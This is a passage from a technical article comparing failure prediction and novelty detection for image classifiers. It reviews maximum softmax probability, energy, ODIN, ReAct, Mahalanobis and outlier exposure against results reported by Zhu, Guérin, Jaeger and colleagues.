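| Score | Failure AUROC | Novelty AUROC |
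|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 96% | 20% |
| Density ratio | 88% | 85% |

The top class probability does much worse than chance at novelty detection, because most novel inputs lie further from the boundary between the classes than most familiar ones. The density ratio does fairly well at failure prediction, but only because few familiar inputs fall in the gap between these particular classes. If the class centres are moved to −1 and +1, the gap fills up and familiar inputs become most common at 0, where the classifier can do no better than chance. The density ratio then ranks inputs in the reverse of the order that Chow's rule requires. Its AUROC for failure prediction drops to 20%, compared with 80% for the top class probability.

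Both scores here are perfect for their own task, so the disagreement doesn't come from poor training or a badly chosen threshold. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the point with a similar pair of normal classes and call it a misalignment of reject regions. They use it to explain why methods built for novelty detection often harm failure prediction.

### Novel inputs between the classes

MSP is the standard baseline for both tasks, which would be unlikely if it usually scored 20% on one of them. Its success depends on where novel inputs fall. Zhu and colleagues point out that inputs from new classes tend to lie far from the centres of the known classes, which can put them either beyond the known classes or between them. A novel input between known classes gets a low top class probability, as an ambiguous familiar input does.

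If the novel inputs in the example form a cluster centred on 0, with standard deviation 0.5, instead of being evenly spread, the density ratio and the top class probability both rise steadily with distance from 0. The two scores then put all inputs in the same order, so MSP is the best possible score for both tasks, with a novelty AUROC of 95%. The rules still have different thresholds. The density-ratio rule rejects everything between −0.97 and 0.97, including 94% of the errors.

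How often novel inputs land in the low-confidence region depends partly on the network. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) tested this by fixing the weights of a small network's final layer in several arrangements, then training the rest of the network to recognise three handwritten digits. Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy, but with pictures of clothing as the novel inputs, novelty AUROC varied widely. It was high only for the theoretically best arrangement and for a final layer that had trained normally. So a classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor guide to how well its MSP detects novel ones.

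Even where the regions overlap, you can't tell from a low top class probability whether an input is ambiguous or novel. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large training collection, show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues found that networks were rightly uncertain about such pictures, and that scores based on label uncertainty separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

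In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which MSP carries no information about novelty. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given two blurred images, either of which could show a fox. The true probabilities are 45% cat, 45% dog and 10% fox for the first image, and 5%, 5% and 90% for the second. The classifier rescales the cat and dog probabilities to add up to 100%, so it assigns 50% to each in both cases. Any MSP threshold therefore accepts both images or rejects both, while the best novelty detector would reject only the probable fox.

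### Novel compared with what?

Chow's rule doesn't depend on the novel inputs, so it stays the same when they change, but the density-ratio rule changes completely. The table below uses the same familiar classes, *c* and π as the original example.

| Novel inputs | Density-ratio rule rejects | Errors it rejects | Novel inputs it rejects | Novel inputs Chow's rule rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from −10 to 10 | Beyond −3.66 or 3.66 | Almost none | 63% | 3.5% |
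| Cluster at 0, standard deviation 0.5 | Between −0.97 and 0.97 | 94% | 95% | 51% |
| Cluster at 6, standard deviation 1 | Above 3.83 | Almost none | 99% | Almost none |

When novel inputs cluster at 6, the best rule accepts an input at −9 because novel inputs are even rarer there than familiar ones, which almost never occur there either. The density-ratio rule classifies an input as novel if it is more typical of an alternative distribution than of the training data, and someone has to specify that alternative. If the alternative were the system's own imagery, the same formula would give a source judgement.

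Nobody knows in advance what novel inputs will look like, so one option is to leave them out of the rule and reject any input whose familiar density is low. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) shows that this amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. The resulting rule is the best one if that assumption holds, but can do arbitrarily badly if it doesn't. In the example, a detector that kept rejecting inputs beyond 3.66 would catch almost none of the cluster at 0. For photographs, evenly spread novel inputs would be images of random coloured pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that a detector suited to telling photographs from static is much use for telling dogs from foxes.

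Li and colleagues show that a better model of the training data can make a worse novelty detector. In their example, familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model scores inputs far below 0 as novel, although novel inputs rarely occur there, and its AUROC is 86%. A model that wrongly centers the familiar inputs on a very large negative number always ranks lower inputs as more familiar. That happens to be the right order, so its AUROC is higher, at 92%.

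Density is also a flawed measure of familiarity because it depends on the coordinates used to record the data, a problem that Le Lan and Dinh (2020) examine in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose a measurement lies between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*, so that values near 0 look unusual. If we instead record the square of each measurement, we lose no information, but the density becomes 1 everywhere, so no value looks more unusual than any other. The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But the ratio requires the second density, which Narasimhan and colleagues observe is unlikely to be available. Real methods substitute a guess, such as a collection of unrelated photographs, or use a measure of distance.

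### What the derivations take for granted

Both rules assume known probabilities. In practice, Chow's rule uses a network's softmax output in place of the true class probabilities, so the threshold 1 − *c* is unreliable when the network is overconfident. A new threshold fixes this if the overconfidence is uniform, since the ranking of inputs is unchanged, but not if the network is more overconfident for some classes or kinds of input than for others, which makes the ranking itself wrong. Density ratios for images are even harder to estimate, because the estimate has to cover regions with no training data.

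The argument for misalignment also assumes that failure prediction and novelty detection are separate aims. A user who wants to reject both errors and novel inputs needs another rule, and Franc and colleagues prove that the best one uses a weighted sum of the two quantities.

Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to new-class shift, which is the assumption most likely to mislead. Under covariate shift, accepting a novel input need not produce a wrong answer. Suppose the inputs beyond 3.66 in the example are members of the +2 class photographed in brighter light. The density-ratio rule treats accepting any of them as a mistake, even though the classifier labels them correctly. Chow's rule needs no change, because it depends only on the probability of each label given the input, which covariate shift does not change. But a network has learned those probabilities only where it had training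 data. Its near-total confidence in the +2 class at *x* = 5 is an extrapolation, and there are too few familiar inputs there to check it.

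## Why do methods built to find novel inputs often make errors harder to find?

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is often high for inputs that look nothing like the training data, so most novelty methods replace it with another quantity from the network, usually one that reflects how strongly the network responds to an input. That quantity gives less weight to how close the second-best answer came. On familiar inputs, a close second is one of the best signs of a likely mistake, so the replacement tends to lose information that failure prediction needs. The amount lost varies widely between methods.

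### Level and gap

Two simple scores bring back the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The maximum logit is just the largest logit. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for MSP, is a smoothed version of it:

energy score = log [sum of exp(*z_k*) over all classes *k*]

The original paper defines "energy" with the opposite sign, so familiar inputs have low energy. Here, a high score means the input is familiar, as with other monitoring scores. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 test photograph an MSP of 1.00 and a picture of a house number an MSP of 0.99. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, a much clearer difference.

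Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives two familiar photographs. One is a close-up of a furry animal with strong signs of both classes, and its logits are 10 and 9. The other shows a small, faint, but unmistakable dog, and its logits are 5 and 0.

| Score | Logits (10, 9) | Logits (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 |
| Energy score | 10.3 | 5.0 |

If the softmax probabilities are accurate, the first answer has a 27% chance of being wrong and the second less than 1%. MSP ranks the second answer higher, as a failure predictor should. The maximum logit and the energy score both rank the first much higher. That may be sensible for novelty detection, since familiar pictures tend to produce large logits, but it is the wrong order for deciding which answer to trust.

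Liu and colleagues derive an identity that links the scores:

energy score = maximum logit − log MSP

The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). That log is never positive, so subtracting it can only raise the score. If two inputs have the same maximum logit, the energy score is higher for the one the classifier is *less* sure about. Logits of 10 and 9 give 10.3, while 10 and 0 give 10.0. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) use the same algebra in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* to compare the three scores. Higher logits for the other classes lower an input's MSP, raise its energy score and do not affect its maximum logit.

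This term works against failure prediction, but it is small. With 100 classes it can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6, and it is close to zero for confident answers. The maximum logit usually dominates the energy score and is often high for clear pictures of familiar things, so the score can still predict failures better than chance.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score, unlike MSP, is aligned with the density of the inputs, which would make it a natural part of the density-ratio rule. But the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training doesn't fix. Adding 5 to every logit adds 5 to the energy score without changing the softmax output or the training loss. Trained networks may still give familiar inputs higher energy scores in practice, which would be useful, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

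### ODIN and the runner-up

ODIN keeps the softmax but changes it in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature, often 1,000, before applying softmax. This can change how inputs rank only when there are more than two classes, because with two the score depends only on the gap between the logits. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* shows that at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit lies above the average of the others.

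If the classifier also has a truck class and gives both photographs a truck logit of 0, MSP hardly changes, at 0.73 for the ambiguous photograph and 0.987 for the faint dog. But the ambiguous photograph's top logit is now 5.5 above the average of its other two logits, compared with 5 for the faint dog. ODIN's high-temperature score therefore ranks the ambiguous photograph higher, as the energy score does.

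The ODIN paper treats this averaging as an advantage, which it is for novelty detection. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog produced a high output for "dog", a nearly equal one for "cat" and much lower ones for vehicles. A novel picture produced one high output and a fairly even spread of low ones. Familiar inputs typically have a close runner-up because some of the classes a network learns look alike, but MSP gives the dog photograph a lower score because of it. Averaging removes most of this effect. With 100 classes, the runner-up contributes only one ninety-ninth of the average, so a near tie barely changes the score.

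According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later researchers concluded that ODIN succeeded mainly because of this return to the logits, and this conclusion led to scores such as the maximum logit.

ODIN also shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the top softmax score, then scores the altered picture. The shift usually raises the score of a familiar picture more than that of a novel one. To choose the temperature and the size of the shift, the experimenters held out 1,000 pictures from each novel collection and picked the settings that detected them best, without taking mistakes on familiar pictures into account.

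### Scores that use the features

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that novel pictures tend to activate a few of a network's last-layer features very strongly, which can lift the logits to levels typical of familiar pictures. Their method, ReAct, caps each feature at a fixed limit, usually the value that 90% of activations on familiar data fall below. It then recomputes the logits and usually applies the energy score. On an ImageNet classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, this cut the share of novel pictures accepted from 58% to 31%.

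The cap also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, although a user can avoid this loss by classifying with the uncapped features. Like the energy score, ReAct tends to miss cases where the top classes score almost equally. The cap may make this worse if it trims the features that distinguished the right class from the others.

The Mahalanobis distance can be calculated without the logits. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) fit a Gaussian to the features of each training class, using the same covariance for all classes. They interpret the Mahalanobis score as the log of a probability density. In such a model, the class probabilities depend on the differences between an input's squared distances to the class centres, while the Mahalanobis score uses only the smallest distance.

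The derivation of the optimal rules used two classes on a line, with means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is two standard deviations from both means, so it is equally likely to belong to either class. An input at 4.5 almost certainly belongs to the +2 class, but it is 2.5 standard deviations from that mean. Because the Mahalanobis score depends on distance to the nearest mean, it rates the input at 0 as more reliable than the input at 4.5.

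Feature scores and logit scores also behave differently for a geometric reason. *CORE* (2026) divides a network's features into a part that affects the logits, which it calls the confidence signal, and a remainder that doesn't, which it calls the membership signal. Suppose a network has 512 features and ten classes. The final layer can respond to at most ten independent directions among the features, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. MSP, energy and every other logit score cannot detect a picture that is odd only in those directions.

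A distance computed from all 512 directions can detect such unusual inputs. But a dog that the network nearly mistook for a cat may be unusual in only a few directions, which would leave its distance close to normal. *CORE* criticises existing feature scores for mixing the two signals.

Feature distances aren't reliably better at novelty detection either. Lee and colleagues reported that, with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis method detected 90.9% of novel scenes, compared with 45.6% for ODIN. On ImageNet, however, Sun and colleagues measured an average novelty AUROC of only 55% for the Mahalanobis method, compared with 82% for MSP. They attributed the low score to the difficulty of fitting so many classes.

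### Training familiar and novel apart

Other methods, such as LogitNorm, change the network itself. LogitNorm is based on an observation in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) that the answer depends on the direction of the logits and not on their magnitude. Doubling logits of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises MSP from 0.73 to 0.88 but leaves the answer unchanged. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, ordinary training can keep reducing the loss just by increasing the magnitude. LogitNorm prevents this by dividing the logits by their magnitude during training. It is meant to curb overconfidence on novel inputs, and it has no term that lowers the scores of wrong answers relative to right ones.

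Outlier exposure adds unrelated pictures to the training data. It trains the network to give every class the same softmax probability on these pictures (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). The monitor can then use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which should now be low for novel inputs.

The trouble comes from familiar pictures that resemble the outliers. If familiar and outlier pictures count equally in the loss, the output with the lowest expected loss is a blend. For *K* classes,

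output for class *k* = P(familiar | *x*) × P(class *k* | *x*, familiar) + [1 − P(familiar | *x*)] / *K*

where P(familiar | *x*) is the share of familiar pictures among training pictures like *x*. Take a ten-class network and an oddly lit photograph that is 99% certain to show a dog if it is familiar, but whose P(familiar | *x*) is only 0.7. Its ideal MSP is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.72. An ordinary photograph that no one could confuse with an outlier, but which is only 75% likely to be a dog, keeps an MSP of 0.75. Outlier exposure has reversed the order of the two, although the network has learned exactly what its training asked for.

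If the outliers look nothing like the familiar classes, P(familiar | *x*) is close to 1 for nearly every familiar picture, and the formula gives nearly the ordinary class probabilities. So the harm to error detection should depend on the choice of outliers, and may be slight.

Liu and colleagues also propose a version of this training for the energy score. It penalises familiar pictures that score below one limit and outliers that score above another. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the network labelled the familiar picture correctly, so it pushes low scores up for right and wrong answers alike. On a CIFAR-10 network, this fine-tuning cut the share of novel pictures accepted as familiar from 33% to 3%.

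This loss of contrast isn't inevitable. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that a network that minimised the energy training loss perfectly would have the same class probabilities as an ideal ordinary classifier. Its energy score would depend only on P(familiar | *x*) and would rise with it. The softmax would still contain all the information for ranking errors, and a user would lose it only by monitoring the energy score instead. Real networks fall short of this ideal, and they have to use one set of weights both to classify inputs and to detect novel ones.

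### Zhu and colleagues' measurements

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these methods harm failure prediction. They trained three kinds of image network, ResNet110, WRN-28-10 and DenseNet, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and averaged their results over three runs. Maximum logit, energy, ODIN and ReAct were scored on the ordinary trained networks, while LogitNorm and outlier exposure required new training. This table gives the failure AUROC, in percent:

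| Method | CIFAR-10: ResNet110 | WRN-28-10 | DenseNet | CIFAR-100: ResNet110 | WRN-28-10 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 90.13 | 93.14 | 93.14 | 84.91 | 88.50 | 86.20 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.02 | 93.09 | 91.44 | 83.81 | 86.36 | 84.25 |
| LogitNorm | 88.82 | 91.06 | 88.70 | 79.56 | 82.23 | 78.14 |
| Maximum logit | 85.00 | 90.60 | 89.57 | 77.73 | 85.62 | 79.14 |
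| Energy | 84.72 | 90.47 | 89.21 | 76.80 | 85.05 | 78.03 |
| ReAct | 79.86 | 92.16 | 89.93 | 74.87 | 85.43 | 68.05 |
| ODIN | 79.45 | 74.70 | 82.02 | 68.95 | 81.02 | 75.71 |

None of the 36 results for novelty methods beats MSP on the same kind of network. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one is about 15% with MSP and 31% with ODIN. The AURC, which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over different acceptance rates, nearly doubles from 0.089 with MSP to 0.168 with ODIN.

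The results for maximum logit, energy, ODIN and ReAct are the most convincing. These scores only reorder the same answers from the same networks, so the drop can't come from a worse classifier or a different set of mistakes. The maximum logit does nearly as badly as the energy score even without that score's counterproductive extra term, so most of the harm seems to come from using the level of the logits instead of the gaps between them.

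LogitNorm and outlier exposure are harder to judge because they also lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.7% with LogitNorm and to 71.2% with outlier exposure, so their failure AUROC is measured on a different set of mistakes from the baseline's. AURC, which takes accuracy into account, was worse than the baseline for both methods on all three networks and both datasets.

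Outlier exposure still harms failure prediction the least of the six methods. On CIFAR-10, its failure AUROC was within 0.11 points of the baseline on two networks, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. It also raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which reflects how many of the answers flagged as errors are errors. This measure rose from 40.1% to 43.5% on ResNet110 and by less on the other two networks. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the measure also tends to rise when a network makes more mistakes, and outlier exposure slightly increased mistakes on all three networks. On CIFAR-100, the measure fell.

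Besides the mismatch between the two optimal rules, Zhu and colleagues argue that separating familiar from novel inputs makes errors harder to find because it compresses the differences among the familiar ones. In their CIFAR-10 plots, the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap more under the novelty methods than under ordinary training with MSP. They found the same harm on ImageNet, with two networks that were 70% and 76% accurate, so it isn't limited to small images.

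Calibration methods, which are meant to make predictions with 80% confidence correct 80% of the time, can also make errors harder to find. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, lowered the failure AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 90.13% to 81.41%.

### Later evidence

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, found much the same pattern in networks that recognise human actions from video and a record of the motion between frames. MSP had a higher failure AUROC than the energy score on three of four datasets. The gap was widest on Kinetics-600, where MSP reached 87.3% and the energy score 80.1%. The two were practically tied on EPIC-Kitchens, at about 77%. The maximum logit's AUROC was close to the energy score's on all four datasets.

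The same experiment included entropy, a common novelty score that measures how evenly the softmax output is spread over the classes. Its failure AUROC was within half a point of MSP's on all four datasets. Like MSP, entropy does not depend on the level of the logits, so this result fits the explanation from level and gap better than the claim that all novelty detection methods are bad at finding errors.

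Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, took a single architecture, ResNet-50, and collected 56 versions of it that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They tested 21 novelty detectors on each version with eight collections of novel pictures. For three of the detectors they report how well the score separated right from wrong answers, and how well it separated each of those groups from novel pictures:

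| Detector | Right vs wrong | Right vs novel | Wrong vs novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

KNN measures how far an input's features lie from those of similar training examples. GRAM compares statistics of the features in many layers with those seen in training. GRAM had the second-best average rank of 21 detectors at finding novel inputs, but its score is no better than chance at finding errors. Krumpl and colleagues count this as a strength, since a novelty detector's score shouldn't depend on whether the network labelled a familiar picture correctly.

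MSP is the best of the three at separating novel pictures from familiar ones that the network got right. It falls behind on the novelty test because it gives many familiar mistakes a low score, and the test counts those as false alarms. In this case, the low scores that help MSP predict failures also worsen its result as a novelty detector.

The study also casts doubt on how dependable the gains in novelty detection are. Averaged over the detectors, novelty AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard recipe, then declined slightly, although many engineers assume that a more accurate classifier will detect novelty better. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to recipes that blend training pictures or otherwise regularise heavily, which narrow the range of the maximum logit and increase the overlap between familiar and novel inputs.

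Changing the recipe reduced performance most for detectors that depend on particular activation patterns, such as ReAct. The pairing of detector and recipe explained 21% of the variation in novelty AUROC, more than either the detector or the recipe did alone. The main study covers only ResNet-50, so these proportions may differ for other architectures, although a small additional test on vision transformers agreed with the main findings.

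Shijo and colleagues also found that the best choice among the simplest scores depends on the network. Of MSP, maximum logit and energy, energy let the fewest novel pictures through on MobileNetV3, a small network, and maximum logit did best on Swin, a transformer. On ResNet-50d, MSP was the best and energy the worst. Switching from MSP to energy on that network would worsen novelty detection, at least at the threshold they tested, and would probably worsen error ranking too.

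A logit score that beats MSP on average may still miss most novel inputs of a particular kind. Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures of striped textures. Well over half were classified as familiar, because the networks were as confident about the stripes as about real objects. Logit scores measure the level of the logits rather than the gap between them, but that level still comes from a network that learned only to tell its own classes apart.

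A training recipe can make novel inputs easier to detect and errors harder to find, even if nobody designed it for novelty detection. CutMix pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels accordingly, to improve accuracy. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR-100. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as novel, but it worsened the AURC of MSP on familiar pictures. Krumpl and colleagues, however, list CutMix among the recipes they blame for weaker novelty detection. The results are compatible because the CIFAR-100 comparison detected novelty with KLM, the one detector that Krumpl and colleagues singled out as showing no decline at high accuracy.

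## How well does either test stand in for the other?

Papers on novelty detection often say it is useful for catching wrong answers, but then test only whether a score separates novel inputs from familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes novelty in such tests as a proxy for error. Using this proxy means assuming that what a network knows is the same as what its training data contained. The reverse substitution is just as common, since anyone who uses MSP to detect novelty is treating doubt about the label as a sign of novelty. Although the ideal rules for the two tests differ, either substitution might still work in practice if real errors and real novel inputs mostly coincided.

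### A perfect novelty detector

Guérin and colleagues tested the first substitution with a perfect novelty detector. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew which test images were novel. They used three collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine novel collections. Three contained new classes, three contained test images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. They tested the 27 pairings on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 experiments.

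They then measured what share of each network's errors the perfect detector rejected (its recall) and what share of its rejections were errors (its precision). For new classes, precision was always 1, because no answer to such an image can be right. But median recall across the 18 new-class experiments was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all on familiar images. Recall was even lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks. Precision dropped too, because the networks still classified many of the altered images correctly.

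Even 0.93 is inflated, because recall rises with the share of novel images in the test. Suppose a network is 93% accurate on familiar photographs and receives 1,000 of them, plus 1,000 photographs of new classes. It makes 70 errors on the first group and 1,000 on the second, so a perfect novelty detector catches 93% of all errors. With only 50 photographs of new classes, the same detector catches 50 of 120 errors, or 42%. The second mixture is probably closer to ordinary use, where most inputs come from classes the network knows.

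Under covariate shift, it is unclear which inputs a perfect novelty detector should reject. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images step by step, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no clear point at which the images become novel. If they count as novel from the first step, a perfect novelty detector rejects all the images at that step, including about four that the ResNet classifies correctly for every one it gets wrong.

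### Errors as the target

Guérin and colleagues prefer to test monitors on "out-of-model-scope" detection. A network's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly, and the ideal monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside it. These inputs include familiar and altered images that the network gets wrong, and every image of a new class. Evaluators don't have to decide which inputs count as novel, but the scope, like the failure label, changes with the network.

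In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao propose nearly the same target, and their ImageNet experiments show how much the choice of network matters. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 36% of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 from CLIP, which was trained on far more diverse data, correctly labelled 61%. Averly and Chao set an MSP threshold for each network that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs. The standard network's threshold accepted 72% of the renditions, and CLIP's accepted 92%. If every rendition counts as novel, CLIP's network appears to have the worse monitor even though it labels more of them correctly.

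They also compared five scores, including MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score. MSP let through the fewest mistakes on ordinary photographs for every network they tried, and it was generally the best under covariate shift too. On new classes, no score was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the network. They found that the hard part under covariate shift was accepting an altered image that the network got right while rejecting a familiar image that it got wrong. A novelty detector that treats altered images as novel is supposed to do the opposite, rejecting the altered image and accepting the familiar one.

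Guérin and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of six real monitors changed with the target. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them. It had the highest recall of the six for errors, but not for novelty. The benefit of ReAct was clearer for errors than for novelty. This does not necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that ReAct made errors harder to find, because they counted only errors on familiar images. Out-of-model-scope detection also counts errors on unfamiliar images, which are the great majority of errors in the new-class experiments.

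The choice of target also affects how to build a monitor. The ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and a few such images can greatly enlarge the boxes of Outside-the-Box. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified training images, average recall for errors rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision almost unchanged at 0.68. Leaving them out would make no sense for a pure novelty detector, since training images are familiar even when the network misclassifies them.

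### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues also object that the outlier label is assigned without regard to the classifier. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, therefore scores every detector by AURC on the network's actual failures. It uses six collections of familiar images, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and microscope images of tissue. The shifts include new sub-classes of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and entirely new classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and averaged most results over five runs. In the new-class tests, they left out familiar images that the network had misclassified, so flagging them did not affect a detector's score.

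The vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 shows the pattern well. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New sub-classes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

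On familiar images, using the Mahalanobis distance to decide which predictions to accept results in about 1.5 times as many accepted errors as using MSP, averaged over all levels of coverage. Under sub-class shift, it results in more than twice as many. A likely reason is that images of an unfamiliar subtype of a known class lie far from the training features even when the network classifies them correctly, so the distance flags many correct predictions.

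The order reverses for two of the three sets of new classes. This reversal matters more than it seems to from the raw figures, because every novel image a user accepts counts as an error, so no score can get close to zero. If half the images are novel and the network is right about all the others, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 153 on this scale, so a drop from 238 to 219 is a fair part of the possible improvement.

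Jaeger and colleagues conclude that novelty methods do best on new classes that look very different from the training data. That is roughly right across their whole benchmark, but MSP beats the Mahalanobis distance on the house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR-100. The maximum logit narrowly beats both, at 452.

Overall, no method beat the two softmax baselines, plain MSP and a version averaged over 50 runs of the network with random units switched off. At least one of them was best or close to best on every familiar test set and under every shift except new classes. Other scores did better on some individual tests. On familiar tissue images, a learned score from a method called Deep Gamblers had an AURC of 4.1, compared with 6.9 for the better baseline (lower is better). But when the tissue images shifted, its AURC was 218, compared with 143 for plain MSP.

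Rounding also put MSP at a disadvantage in many published comparisons. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, and a confident network's top probabilities can be so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's failure AUROC was 94.9% with 64 bits, 85.9% with 32 and 69.3% with 16. Some of the reported advantages over MSP may therefore come from rounding, particularly for accurate transformers.

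### Label uncertainty and feature distance

Conversely, a good failure predictor may not detect novel inputs. Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that expecting a network to be unsure about things it has never seen confuses uncertainty about which label fits better with uncertainty about whether the input is novel. The cat-dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane is an example. Training rewards it for using features that separate cats from dogs, perhaps muzzle length, but not features that cats and dogs share and airplanes lack, such as fur. Its confidence therefore reflects only which animal is the better match, and training on more cats and dogs wouldn't change that.

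Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with 14 ImageNet models. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on the logits also accepted more than 60% of novel images on average. BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did worse. It was 96.3% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on, but its uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second collection, SNLI. The scores clearly failed to detect novelty, but they may not have failed to predict errors, because SNLI uses the same three labels and many of BART's answers to it may have been right.

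Jaeger and colleagues found a related problem with scores meant to separate a network's ignorance from ambiguity in the data. In theory, scores for ignorance should do better on new classes, and scores for ambiguity should do better on familiar images. The ambiguity scores generally did do better on familiar images, but the ignorance scores showed no matching advantage under distribution shift.

Measuring feature distance instead of label uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had a novelty AUROC of only 54%.

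They trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and novel images to estimate how well any feature score could do. Real detectors can't be trained this way because their builders don't have the novel images. For ImageNet and a carefully chosen set of new classes, the oracle's error stayed above 5% even with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data. They call this remaining error "irreducible", which is too strong because the oracle was a linear classifier and a more flexible one might separate more of the images. The real detectors still did much worse than the linear oracle.

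Much of that shortfall came from features irrelevant to the particular novel images. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given novel collection, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average. With one transformer, the directions that helped most on one collection made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose the right directions in advance.

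Training a network on examples of novelty has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class meaning "neither". The classifier put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 network better at detecting most new classes, but lowered its accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%, so the network made more of the errors that a failure predictor has to catch.

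### False alarms on familiar mistakes

Most novelty detectors flag wrong answers on familiar images more often than right ones, so the two tasks are related. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) tested four detectors on a CIFAR-10 network with four collections of novel images. All four were much worse at distinguishing novel images from familiar ones the network had misclassified than from those it had classified correctly. Their FPR95 ranged from 39% to 85% for the misclassified images and from 11% to 37% for the correctly classified ones.

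A novelty detector's false alarms can cluster on a network's mistakes and still predict those mistakes poorly, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a network classifies 1,900 familiar photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly, and the detector flags 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. It raises 135 false alarms, 95 on correct answers and 40 on mistakes. Mistakes therefore make up about 30% of the false alarms but only 5% of the photographs, yet the detector still misses 60 of the 100 mistakes.

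The two tests probably overlap because ambiguous familiar images and some novel ones both fall in the region between the known classes. Misclassified images that look like typical members of the wrong class lie outside that region, so a novelty detector misses them.

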